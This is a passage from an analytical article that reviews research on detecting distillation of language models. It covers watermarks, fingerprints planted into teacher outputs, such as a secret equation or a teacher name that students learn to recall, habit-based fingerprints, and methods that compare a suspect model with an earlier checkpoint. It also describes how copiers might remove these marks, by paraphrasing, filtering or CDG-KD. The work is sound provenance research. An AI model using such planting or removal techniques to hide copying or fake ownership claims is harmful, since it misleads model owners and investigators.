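For an average of 0.52 over 10,000 points, the formula limits the chance of a false alarm to about 0.0003. As with Meta's decoy keys, the calculation relies only on the randomness of the key. In 100 trials with students of the unmarked teacher, false alarms were no more common than the formula allows.

For the same quality of teacher output, the new fingerprint gave stronger evidence than the ordinary watermark in all three subjects. On GSM8K, at one matched level of teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the fingerprint and 0.09 with the watermark. Even a p-value of 0.01 would be weak support for a public accusation.

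In the most realistic test, Xu and colleagues used only the text written by Llama students, comparing 100 students of the marked teacher with 100 of the unmarked one. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the ordinary watermark detected 24%. These figures aren't comparable with Meta's, which used a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because a test with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have an actual false-positive rate of almost 3%.

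The advantage also shrinks if the owner has the exact text the student trained on. Both methods then give strong evidence. They performed about equally well on programs, and on maths when the student was a Llama model.

The fingerprint makes the teacher much less accurate. At the strength that detected 55% of students, the teacher solved 67% of the maths problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8% for the same teacher without a mark, on a different set of GSM8K problems. No provider would accept that loss for all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest switching the fingerprint on only for requests that look like distillation.

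Used that way, it could complement account records like Anthropic's. But it would miss accounts the provider hadn't recognised, and the student would probably learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In a test with a stronger fingerprint, which cut the teacher's accuracy to 52%, the evidence weakened as the share of marked text fell, and neither method worked well at the lowest shares. A copier who checks the answers before training would also discard many of the marked ones, and might notice that the teacher was making more mistakes.

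Xu and colleagues did not test whether the fingerprint survives attempts to remove it, such as rewording or filtering the text, or training the student further on other data. They did vary how the student trained, by updating all its weights or by storing the base model at lower precision, and the new method did better than the ordinary watermark each time. The fingerprint is still a preference for certain tokens after certain pairs of tokens, so it may well share the vulnerability to rewording that Chang and colleagues found in token watermarks.

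### A false fact in the reasoning

Ma and colleagues plant an arbitrary equation, such as "x137 = 666", in only 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. They have a large model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each of these traces to include the equation somewhere inconspicuous while keeping the steps and the final answer the same. To test a suspect model, the owner supplies the left side of the equation and checks whether the model completes it.

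The next table shows how often this worked, compared with an ordinary green-list watermark in every trace.

| Student | Planted equation, 5 queries | 20 queries | Green-list watermark, 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 39% | 88% |

With five queries, the test gave no false alarms on students of the unmarked teacher. With 20, the false-alarm rate was 2% for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for the other students. With the mark, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute similar gains elsewhere in the paper to the rewriting model, which corrects some of the teacher's mistakes.

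These percentages come from 100 repeated tests with different prompts, so they measure how reliably the test works on a given student, not what share of all students would inherit the equation. The comparison also puts the green-list watermark at a disadvantage, because that watermark needs a lot of text and the comparison uses only 20 answers, whereas Meta's test uses 1,900.

Two other planted statements worked about as well in most cases. One taught students to name "Canada Goose" as their teacher, and the other taught them to answer "Yes" when asked whether they were distilled from watermarked outputs. The "Canada Goose" answer is much better evidence, because a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked outputs might easily answer "Yes" to a leading question but is unlikely to give that name. A long random number would be better still, because the owner could calculate the probability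 of a model producing it by chance.

### Why a statement can survive rewording

Ma and colleagues tested three ways a copier might remove the mark before or during training: paraphrasing the traces, filtering them, and applying CDG-KD, a published method for removing token watermarks during distillation. The equation remained detectable after all three, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect.

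A token watermark depends on the exact words. Changing "the total is therefore" to "so the total comes to" keeps the meaning but replaces the word sequences that carried the mark. A planted equation is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphraser tries to keep it. Names and numbers such as "x137" and "666" also have no synonyms. Whether the paraphraser wrote "x137 equals 666" or "the value of x137 is 666", the student would still learn the same association.

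Ma and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing reinforced the association. This is plausible, since a student trained on several wordings of a fact may rely less on any one of them. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by comparing varied wordings with repeated copies of one wording.

CDG-KD probably failed for a related reason. It detects shifts in how often a model uses particular tokens, and the planted equation causes hardly any shift until someone asks about it.

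The filter deleted three tokens on either side of every equals sign. Surprisingly, an equation as short as "x137 = 666" survived. The rewriting model may sometimes have expressed the equation in words, or part of it may have fallen outside the deleted stretch. The filter also did the most damage to the students' maths, because worked solutions are full of equals signs.

These experiments don't establish Ma and colleagues' conclusion that any change strong enough to hide the mark "also destroys the reasoning quality that motivated distillation". None of the three attacks hid the mark, so they can't show how hiding it would affect the reasoning. All three lowered the students' accuracy, but Meta's students became better at maths after a capable model reworded their training text. The paraphraser in Ma and colleagues' experiments was Parrot, a tool from 2021. A copier with a current model could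 do less harm to the reasoning, and such a model might also detect statements that have nothing to do with the problem.

The tests assume that the copier doesn't know the planted statement and learns from a single teacher. The first assumption is reasonable while the owner keeps the statement secret. If it leaks, a copier can search for it, and a rival can train it into a model that was not copied to support a false ownership claim. The second assumption does not fit all of Anthropic's cases, since Zhipu also harvested another American company's model. With several teachers, fewer than 10% of the training traces would carry the mark. Ma and colleagues also note that they tested mainly supervised fine-tuning, so a student that learns from a teacher's scores could fail to learn the statement at all.

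### Habits that appear in ordinary answers

Many fingerprints consist of a secret question and a fixed reply, which the owner trains into a model before releasing it. They can identify a copy of the weights, but a distiller won't collect the reply without asking the secret question. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four fingerprints that depend on special prompts or conversations, along with a token watermark confined to maths, and found that none of the five carried over to a student.

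Their own fingerprint, PROSE, is a habit that appears whenever the model answers questions on a chosen subject. For maths, they wrote four private patterns for the last sentence of an answer. One pattern covers both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added", because it specifies how the calculation, the result and the number relate but not the wording. They then trained the teacher on 500 maths answers that ended in these patterns and 500 ordinary answers on other subjects.

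To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new maths questions and counts the answers whose last sentence fits a pattern. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 answers each. Sun and colleagues cautiously assumed that an innocent model might still match up to 2.95% of the time, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the threshold is then

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 2.95 + 18.58 \approx 21.5$$

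or 22 matches after rounding up. The first term is the highest average to expect from an innocent model, and the second allows for luck.

For the distillation test they trained students on 1,000 examples each and varied how many were maths.

| Share of maths in the training data | Matches on 100 maths questions | Matches on 100 unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 57 | 0 |
| 10% | 78 | 0 |
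| 20% | 82 | 0 |
| 80% | 93 | 0 |

Fifty maths answers were enough to take a student well past the threshold. This result can't be compared directly with the one for Meta's watermark, which the new test could not detect when 10% or less of the training text was marked. In the PROSE experiment, every maths answer the student saw came from the marked teacher. Maths answers from other sources would have given the student competing examples of how to end an answer, and Sun and colleagues did not test that. They also ran the distillation test only on Qwen2.5-3B.

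The threshold also depends on the subject. In a medical version of PROSE, unmarked models matched the patterns 6 to 10 times in 100, so the same calculation would put the threshold at about 35. The marked models still scored at least 64.

Some evidence suggests that the habit survives rewording. When Sun and colleagues translated the marked models' answers into French and back, 79 to 90% of the maths answers still matched. However, they didn't test this on a student's training text. Translation also tends to preserve sentence structure, so a copier who reorganised the conclusions might do more damage.

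In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) chose a simpler habit. A standing instruction made the teacher end its answers with a follow-up question. Small students from three model families picked this up, at 89% of the teacher's rate for Gemma, 81% for OLMo and 45% for Qwen. They reworded the questions put to the teacher but not its answers, so they don't know whether the habit would survive rewording of the training text. The habit is also common, so a commercial suspect might have it because its own developer wanted it, whereas the students in this study were base models that had never learned to act as assistants.

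Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who learned their private patterns could try to remove them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a malicious company hosting a fingerprinted model could bypass ten recent fingerprint schemes while keeping the model useful.

### Innocent students in the calibration

Meta checked its test on students of an unmarked teacher. Such students will be common, because providers that start marking their outputs have usually been selling unmarked text for years.

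*WoE Wrote It?* tests whether students learn a watermark placed in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The owner trains three secretly chosen experts to make green words more likely. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to see where those experts would have been active, then counts the green words that follow. The watermark is mainly meant to identify text from stolen weights, but students without experts also learned it. The detector recognised 79% of texts from a Llama student with 8 billion parameters trained on 40,000 passages from one marked teacher, and 81% when a different marked teacher was used.

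The intended false-positive rate was 1%, but the measured rates were 1.4% and 1.3% for students of the same teachers without the mark. The researchers had set the threshold using text from people, the unmarked teacher, another model family and a fine-tuned version of the teacher, but none from students. They recommend adding text from unmarked students.

The excess could be due to chance. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 texts would produce 14 or more false alarms about one time in seven. The paper also reports the highest rate among several versions of the watermark, which makes a chance excess more likely. Its other results are stronger evidence for calibrating the threshold on several sources of text. For one teacher, a threshold based only on the unmarked model's own text wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing. Even the threshold based on all four sources flagged up to 5.5%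 of innocent text when the model always chose its most likely next word.

These rates apply to single texts. If the false positive rate in a test of whole models rose from 1% to 5%, the chance that a flagged model is a copy would fall from 81% to 46% in the earlier example of 10,000 suspects.

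## Comparing a suspect with its own earlier checkpoint

A watermark or fingerprint helps only if the provider planted it before the copying. Claude's text had no watermark until August 2026, for example, so anyone investigating earlier copying has to rely on habits the teacher has by accident. Rawat and colleagues look for those habits by comparing the suspect with its own earlier checkpoint. Their method almost always picks the right teacher from a list that includes it. It is much less reliable when the real teacher may be missing from the list, which will often be the case in a real investigation.

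### A precedent in image models

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, framed detection as choosing a student model's teacher from several candidates. They had the weights of the student, an image model, and could query the candidates, but they had none of the training images. So they trained a generator to produce images that the student classified confidently, gave these images to every model and compared the resulting probabilities. They chose the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the student.

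With 100 generated images, this was right 87% of the time with four candidates on CIFAR-10 and 75% of the time with three candidates on ImageNet, both standard collections of labelled photographs. Shi and colleagues also tested ten published models that generate images from text, with three possible teachers. They compared the images each model generated from an empty prompt, and with 50 or more images they identified every teacher correctly.

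The student classifiers learned partly from correct labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities. The method became unreliable when the teacher's probabilities had less than half the weight, because a student's outputs could then be as close to those of an independent model with the same architecture as to its teacher's.

With a multiple-choice test, investigators don't have to decide how much similarity is suspicious, but they must assume that one of the candidates is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues start with the same assumption and then try to relax it.

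### Measuring the change

A language model's loss on a text is the average negative log-probability it gives to each token, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Choosing the candidate teacher whose answers have the lowest loss under the suspect model can misidentify the teacher, as the example below shows.

| Author of the text | Loss under the reference | Loss under the suspect | Fall in loss |
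|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Comparing the suspect with its earlier checkpoint points to A, because A's text became much more predictable during the suspect's later training. The typical probability of a token rose from about 20% to 33% for A's text, and from 29% to 35% for B's. Raw likelihood points to B, whose text has the lower loss under the suspect, but that text was already easy to predict before the later training.

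For a question $x$ and candidate $k$'s answer $y_k$, the score is

$$f_k(x) = \ell_R(x, y_k) - \ell_S(x, y_k)$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the losses under the reference and the suspect. Rawat and colleagues average this over about 200 questions and choose the candidate with the highest average.

The correction made a large difference in the experiments Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Raw likelihood identified the right teacher for only 2 of 19 students, fewer than expected from random guessing among the four candidates. It never picked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even for that model's own students. The researchers note that GPT-OSS-120B tends to leave out subjects and articles when it reasons. Such clipped text is probably hard for most language models to predict, so a student's loss on it could stay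 relatively high even after the student had learned a lot from GPT-OSS-120B.

A short calculation shows why the score responds so quickly to training. Suppose the suspect is the reference model after one small training step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a teacher's text $y$. To a first approximation, the score of any other text $z$ is then

$$f(z) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_R(z),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_R(y) \rangle$$

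where $\log p_R$ is the reference's average log-probability per token. Training on $y$ therefore raises the score of every text whose gradient points in a similar direction. This includes new text by the same teacher, but it can also include text by another model that writes in much the same way.

The calculation helps explain why Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after only 32 training examples. However, that result shows only that the method can rank four candidates when one is known to be the teacher. Detecting distillation without that knowledge requires one candidate to be clearly ahead of the others, which may take more training of the student.

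Rawat and colleagues describe the method as black-box, but the investigator needs the probabilities that both the suspect and the reference assign to somebody else's text. Many paid services don't provide these, so the method usually works only if the developer has published both models' weights. The candidate teachers only need to supply text.

### Picking the teacher from a list

For the controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-3-8B or Llama-3.3-70B, using about 1,000 answers each time. They used two sets of maths questions, which gave 24 students, and kept the 19 that improved at maths. They then added Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students, to the list of candidate teachers and tested each student on the questions it had not trained on.

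The method ranked the right teacher first for all 19 students, and did so again when the test questions were about programming. Meta's watermark test, by contrast, performed close to chance when its questions changed from maths to programming.

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, six released by DeepSeek and one, s1.1-32B, by outside researchers. The method chose R1 over nine other candidate teachers, including Claude, o1 and o3, for all seven models with both sets of questions. This test is more realistic, because Rawat and colleagues didn't know which prompts DeepSeek had used or how it had filtered the answers. But all seven models had the same teacher, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work for other teachers.

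The reported accuracy is also based on the better of two ways of combining the scores. One compares the averages, and the other sorts each candidate's scores and compares them rank by rank. An investigator would have to choose between them in advance. The choice probably matters little here, since the right teacher also came out ahead in at least 97% of the rank-by-rank comparisons on average, but it could matter in closer cases.

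### Failures without an attacker

Identification depends on having teacher text that resembles the student's training data. R1's full responses average about 3,600 to 5,100 words, depending on the questions, while its final answers average fewer than 300. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public models fell from 100% to zero, below the 10% expected from guessing. The students had learned from long reasoning traces, and the other candidates' samples had not been cut this way, so a model that also reasons at length, such as QwQ-32B-Preview, may have looked like a better match.

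Final answers can still identify a teacher when the student learned from them. Llama-3.3-70B writes no separate reasoning trace, and the method ranked it first for all seven of its students in the controlled experiments. Hidden reasoning is therefore mainly a problem for outsiders, because a provider has its own model's full traces and can test with whichever text the copier collected.

Unusual prompts can cause a similar mismatch. Rawat and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer in a special format that changes how it sets out its work, trained four students on the results, and then tested them with ordinary prompts. The method identified the teacher for only two of the four, whereas it had done so for every student in the main experiment. It identified three of the four after the researchers put a few of the student's own answers before each question to the candidate teachers, so that the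 candidates would write more like the student. This problem is realistic, since Anthropic reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request it sent to Claude.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. For Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, identification was perfect when the reference was a Llama model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, but wrong every time when it was a base model without that training. The score reflects every change between the reference and the suspect, so using a base model mixes the effects of Meta's instruction training with those of distillation. That may have made Llama-3.3-70B, also made by Meta, look like the teacher.

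A reference can also be too recent, in which case it may already have learned from the teacher. When Jang and colleagues used an already distilled model as the reference for 12 of its descendants, the method identified the teacher of only 3 on maths questions.

All these failures happened without anyone trying to hide anything. Rawat and colleagues did not test deliberate erasure. They also leave open what would happen if a copier had one model rewrite another's answers before training on them. In that case, the method might identify the original teacher, the rewriter, a mixture of the two or neither.

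### Deciding whether the teacher is on the list

One candidate always ranks first, even when none of them taught the suspect, so Rawat and colleagues use the margin to detect distillation. The margin is the gap between the two highest average scores. In the example above, the margin is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. If the real teacher is not among the candidates, their scores should be similar and the margin small.

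They choose a threshold $\tau$ for the margin using students whose teachers they know. They then test whether the suspect's margin, $\delta$, is above it by more than the choice of questions could explain:

$$t = \frac{\delta - \tau}{s_d / \sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of questions and $s_d$ is how much the gap between the top two candidates varies across questions. With a margin of 0.30, a threshold of 0.067, an $s_d$ of 0.5 and 200 questions, $t$ is 6.6 and the p-value is below one in a billion. The test then multiplies the p-value by the number of other candidates, because the leader was chosen for having the highest score. A result counts as a detection only if it is significant on both sets of questions and the top candidate is the same teacher in each.

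The threshold did not transfer well from the controlled trials to the seven public R1 students. Half the trials included the true teacher and half left it out, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The threshold of 0.067 was right in 85.5% of the controlled trials, the same trials used to choose it, but in only 53.6% of the trials with the public students.

The original threshold was probably too low for those models. When Rawat and colleagues chose a new threshold for each R1 student using the other six, accuracy rose to 93%. The full test detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was off the list. It missed s1.1-32B, whose margin on one set of questions was 0.105, below that trial's threshold of 0.176.

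The controlled results varied a lot between teachers. The last two columns show how often the test named a wrong teacher after the researchers removed the right one from the list.

| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, calibrated with its other students | False detections, calibrated without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
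| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Llama's students produced small margins, so the test missed most of them even though it always ranked Llama first. Including these students in the calibration also lowers the threshold, which can then be too low for students of a teacher with a stronger signal. Rawat and colleagues attribute the five false detections to this, but caution that three teachers are too few to be sure.

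A provider investigating copies of its model could train students of that model and calibrate the test on them. This would help it detect real copies, but it wouldn't prevent false detections, which arise when the suspect learned from some other model. The provider would also need students of the other models the suspect might have learned from, and it may not know which those are.

Jang and colleagues found more false detections when they repeated the test on two groups of 19 students. For students trained on maths, there were 3 when the calibration included the true teacher's other students and 10 when it did not. For students trained on conversation, there were 5 when it included them and 12 when it did not.

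These rates don't measure how often the test would flag a model that wasn't distilled, because every model in these trials was a distilled student. Removing the teacher from the list tests whether the method identifies the wrong teacher, but not whether it would flag a model trained entirely on its developer's own data.

The p-values don't show how many innocent models would also pass the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues argue a proof of training requires. A small p-value means only that the margin would probably stay above the threshold if the investigator asked more questions of the same kind. In Jang and colleagues' maths experiments, the test produced a p-value as low as $10^{-78}$ on one set of questions even after they had removed the true teacher, because it measured a real difference between two candidates, neither of which had taught the student.

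The p-value in Chen and Du's test does estimate this, but the test requires innocent models built like the suspect and questions that the suspect trained on. Rawat and colleagues' method needs neither, so it is easier to use on a real company's model, but its results are harder to interpret.

### How a wrong teacher can look right

Candidate teachers often learn from one another. Suppose a suspect learned from model A and has never seen any text from model B, but B also learned from A. B's writing will resemble A's, so training on A's text also makes B's text easier for the suspect to predict. The scores might look like this:

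| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A, the real teacher | 0.50 |
| B, another student of A | 0.35 |
| C, an unrelated model | 0.08 |

With A, the real teacher, on the list, the margin is 0.15. Without A, B leads C by 0.27, so the evidence looks stronger even though the right answer is missing. At a threshold of 0.176, the investigator would miss A when it was on the list and wrongly identify B when it was not.

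Such connections are common. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to trace how developers had used other models to build four well-documented releases. The agent found 1,060 dependencies in public papers, code and data descriptions, with chains up to eight steps long. The count is a minimum, because it includes only what developers disclosed. But many of the dependencies involve tasks such as filtering data, which may leave little sign in the finished model.

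One chain of dependencies links the fine-tuning data of DR Tulu, an open research model, to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through a system called ScholarQA, so DR Tulu could have picked up some of Claude's habits indirectly. In several cases, the developers had not known about the dependencies. Even a correct match with a teacher would therefore be weak evidence that a developer meant to copy it.

Related candidates are less of a problem when the real teacher is on the list and the reference is good. Jang and colleagues repeated the test on the seven public R1 students after adding other R1-derived models to the candidates. The method still chose R1 for six of the seven students.

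### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call this a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions", partly because their tests cover only students that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it has accused DeepSeek of copying its models. It employs one of the paper's authors and helped fund the research.

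The comparison for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most informative because it has a close reference. QwQ-32B-Preview came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. Between the two versions of QwQ, R1's text became more predictable than any other candidate's, by a clear margin on both sets of questions. This result and the timing both fit with Qwen having trained on R1's outputs. But Qwen might instead have used another model's data that resembled R1's, or its own training might have led to a similar style of reasoning. The experiments can't rule out the second possibility because they included no model that had learned to reason without a teacher. Training on R1's outputs would also not necessarily have been improper, since DeepSeek released R1 openly.

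For DeepSeek-R1, the top candidates were o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model. According to its own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which would have been a much closer reference. A comparison with the older model also includes everything DeepSeek changed while developing V3-Base.

V3-Base could have picked up OpenAI's habits from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies that the company deliberately added such text during the final phase of this training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The company has not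 published the training data, so outsiders can't check these claims. Comparing V3-Base with R1 would at least separate what the model learned from the web and what DeepSeek taught it afterwards.

The result for GPT-OSS is the weakest because OpenAI has released no suitable earlier checkpoint. Rawat and colleagues instead used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, and warn that it is probably an unreliable reference. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. This could mean that OpenAI copied a Chinese company's model, or that all three models share habits that originally came from o1. OpenAI publishes only summaries of o1's reasoning, so the method may underestimate o1's score. With such a distant reference, the ranking could also reflect only which candidates write most like a modern reasoning model.

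### Unusual characters in o1's text

Rawat and colleagues noticed that o1 and o3 use an unusual number of Unicode characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Characters outside ASCII include the round bullet point and many mathematical symbols.

To test whether a suspect has learned this habit, they prepare two versions of each o1 answer. One keeps the original characters, and the other replaces each non-ASCII character with a code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet point. For each version, they measure how much lower the suspect's loss is than the reference's, then subtract the coded version's drop from the original's. A gap near zero means the non-ASCII characters made little difference.

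They trained four students on o1's summarised reasoning and answers, and compared them with nine models from Meta and Google that they did not expect to have learned from o1. The table shows all four students and some of the nine other models.

| Model | Trained on o1's text? | Gap | Significantly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B student | yes | 0.073 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B student | yes | 0.065 | yes |
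| Qwen2.5-1.5B student | yes | 0.059 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B student | yes | 0.057 | yes |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | not expected | 0.037 | yes |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | not expected | 0.007 | yes |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | not expected | 0.007 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not expected | 0.001 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | not expected | −0.073 | no |

Three Gemma models passed the significance test, so significance alone isn't enough to show copying. Rawat and colleagues therefore rely on the size of the gap, which was at least 50% larger for the students than for any other model. That is encouraging, but nine models are too few to show how large the gap can get by chance. Gemma-2-9B's gap was as far below zero as the strongest student's was above it, so ordinary differences between two generations of a model can evidently be this large.

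The experiment also didn't include students of other teachers that use many of the same characters as o1. Without them, a large gap might show that a suspect has learned to write bullet points and mathematical symbols, but not that it learned this from o1.

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.94, more than twelve times that of any known o1 student. The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference, so this is weaker evidence than it may appear. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.83 when Rawat and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 XL, and 0.32 when they compared it with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The known students were compared with their own immediate starting points, but R1 was again compared with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, so much of its gap could reflect general changes in DeepSeek's training data.

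Rawat and colleagues used only 100 questions from one set, and they describe the result as a cue rather than standalone evidence. A developer could also weaken the cue unintentionally, because software that cleans training text often replaces unusual punctuation with simpler characters.

Other habits are easy to see without calculation. Llama-3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 maths answers that Rawat and colleagues checked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200. If a student repeats such phrases, an investigator may have a reason to look further. But a special prompt can stop the teacher from using them, and any developer could train a model to write them without querying Llama or Claude.

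## Tracing the teacher after further training

Rawat and colleagues tested students immediately after distillation and needed a checkpoint from before it. In practice, the company or an outsider may have trained the model further, and the earlier checkpoint may be private. Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation. It needs only text from the suspect and the candidate teachers, and it identified the right teacher for twelve models that had been trained further. However, brief fine-tuning on another teacher's answers hid the original teacher, so a negative result is weak evidence that a company never used that teacher.

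### Grammatical habits

SCOUT analyses grammar rather than vocabulary. Software labels each word with its part of speech, so "Let me check" and "Let me compute" both become the sequence verb, pronoun, verb. Punctuation, numbers and symbols get labels too, so a heading such as "## Step 1" produces a recognisable sequence. A student can therefore show its teacher's habits even when writing about a different problem in different words.

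The idea comes from *Who Taught You That?* (2025), in which Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the outputs of five open teachers, one at a time. Comparing the wording of student and teacher was little better than guessing. A simple classifier using the 50 most common four-label sequences picked the right teacher 51 to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers warned that further fine-tuning might obscure the signal, but did not test this.

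### From label counts to a named teacher

SCOUT takes the first 2,000 characters of each answer and counts every run of three, four or five labels. It then averages each candidate teacher's counts over about 200 questions to get that teacher's profile.

Many runs are common in anybody's English, so they don't help to tell candidates apart. To find them, SCOUT calculates the share of each candidate's profile that a run makes up, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by their average. The ratio is 0.08 for a run that makes up 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1% of three candidates' profiles, and 1.06 for one that makes up 0.1%, 0.1% and 1.0%. SCOUT discards the 15% of runs with the lowest ratios.

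It then measures the distance between the suspect's answer to each question and each candidate's profile:

$$\delta_i(S,T_k) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(S(x_i)),\ \Phi(T_k)\big)$$

Here $\phi(S(x_i))$ is the suspect's set of counts for question $i$ and $\Phi(T_k)$ is the profile of candidate $k$. The distance is 0 if the two use the same runs in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no runs in common.

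The smallest distance can point to the wrong teacher, because some models write in a generic way that resembles everybody. SCOUT therefore checks how far the other candidates are from the same profile. Let $\mu_i(T_k)$ be their average distance from it on question $i$, and $\sigma(T_k)$ the standard deviation of those distances over all the questions. The suspect's score for candidate $k$ is

$$Z(S,T_k) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

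A low score means that the suspect is unusually close to that candidate. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Candidate | Suspect's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Difference | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1.0 |

Raw distance suggests that B is the teacher, but every model is close to B. Subtracting each candidate's average distance suggests C instead. Then dividing by the spread of those distances suggests A, because distances from C vary so much that a difference of 0.25 is unremarkable.

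SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score and measures its lead (1.0 here) over the next lowest. If the lead is below a threshold, SCOUT abstains. The investigator sets the threshold using students whose teachers are known. Abstaining means only that the current text doesn't clearly favour any candidate.

This calibration applies the same correction to every suspect, so it generally can't remove a resemblance specific to one pair of models. For example, if a suspect and a candidate write alike because they share a base model, SCOUT could still misclassify the resemblance as distillation.

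### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

Jang and colleagues ran their main test on twelve published models. Various groups had made these by further training two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any new text from R1. The other two had been trained on more of R1's answers, which makes them easier to trace.

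The researchers asked each model questions from two maths collections and two conversation collections, and gave every method ten candidate teachers. They also asked two commercial language models, as judges, to match the suspect's style to a candidate's. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method assigned to R1.

| Method | Maths: OpenMathInstruct | Maths: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
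|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference-based test, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference-based test, already distilled checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also identified R1 as the teacher of both of DeepSeek's distilled models, but not of either Qwen model they were built on. With only five questions, it identified an average of 10.7 descendants on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

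On maths, the reference-based test does as well as SCOUT when it has the right earlier checkpoint, so SCOUT's advantage is that it doesn't need one. On conversation, even the right checkpoint was little help, possibly because it was a maths model with no training as an assistant. Learning to hold a conversation may have made every candidate's text more predictable, leaving little to distinguish R1.

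SCOUT's perfect score on the conversation data is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how many common runs SCOUT discards. On OASST1, it identified all twelve descendants when it discarded 10 or 15% of the runs, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. The maths results were the same at every setting from 0 to 50%. Jang and colleagues describe 10 to 15% as a stable range, but they found it using the same models they report results on. A test on new models with the setting fixed in advance would be more convincing.

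The twelve descendants also share one teacher and come from only two distilled parents, so they provide much weaker confirmation than twelve independent models would. SCOUT also had to choose one of the ten candidates each time.

### Why reinforcement learning may preserve the signature

Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen series of public checkpoints, covering five teachers and models of up to 32 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they measured how much closer the model was to its known teacher than to the other candidates. This margin rose after distillation in every series and was still above its starting level in all 42 measurements they made after further training.

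This test is easier than naming an unknown teacher, because any margin above the starting level counts as a success. Further training also often weakened the signature. The margin was higher than the distilled parent's for seven of the twelve R1 descendants on OpenMathInstruct and for three on s1.

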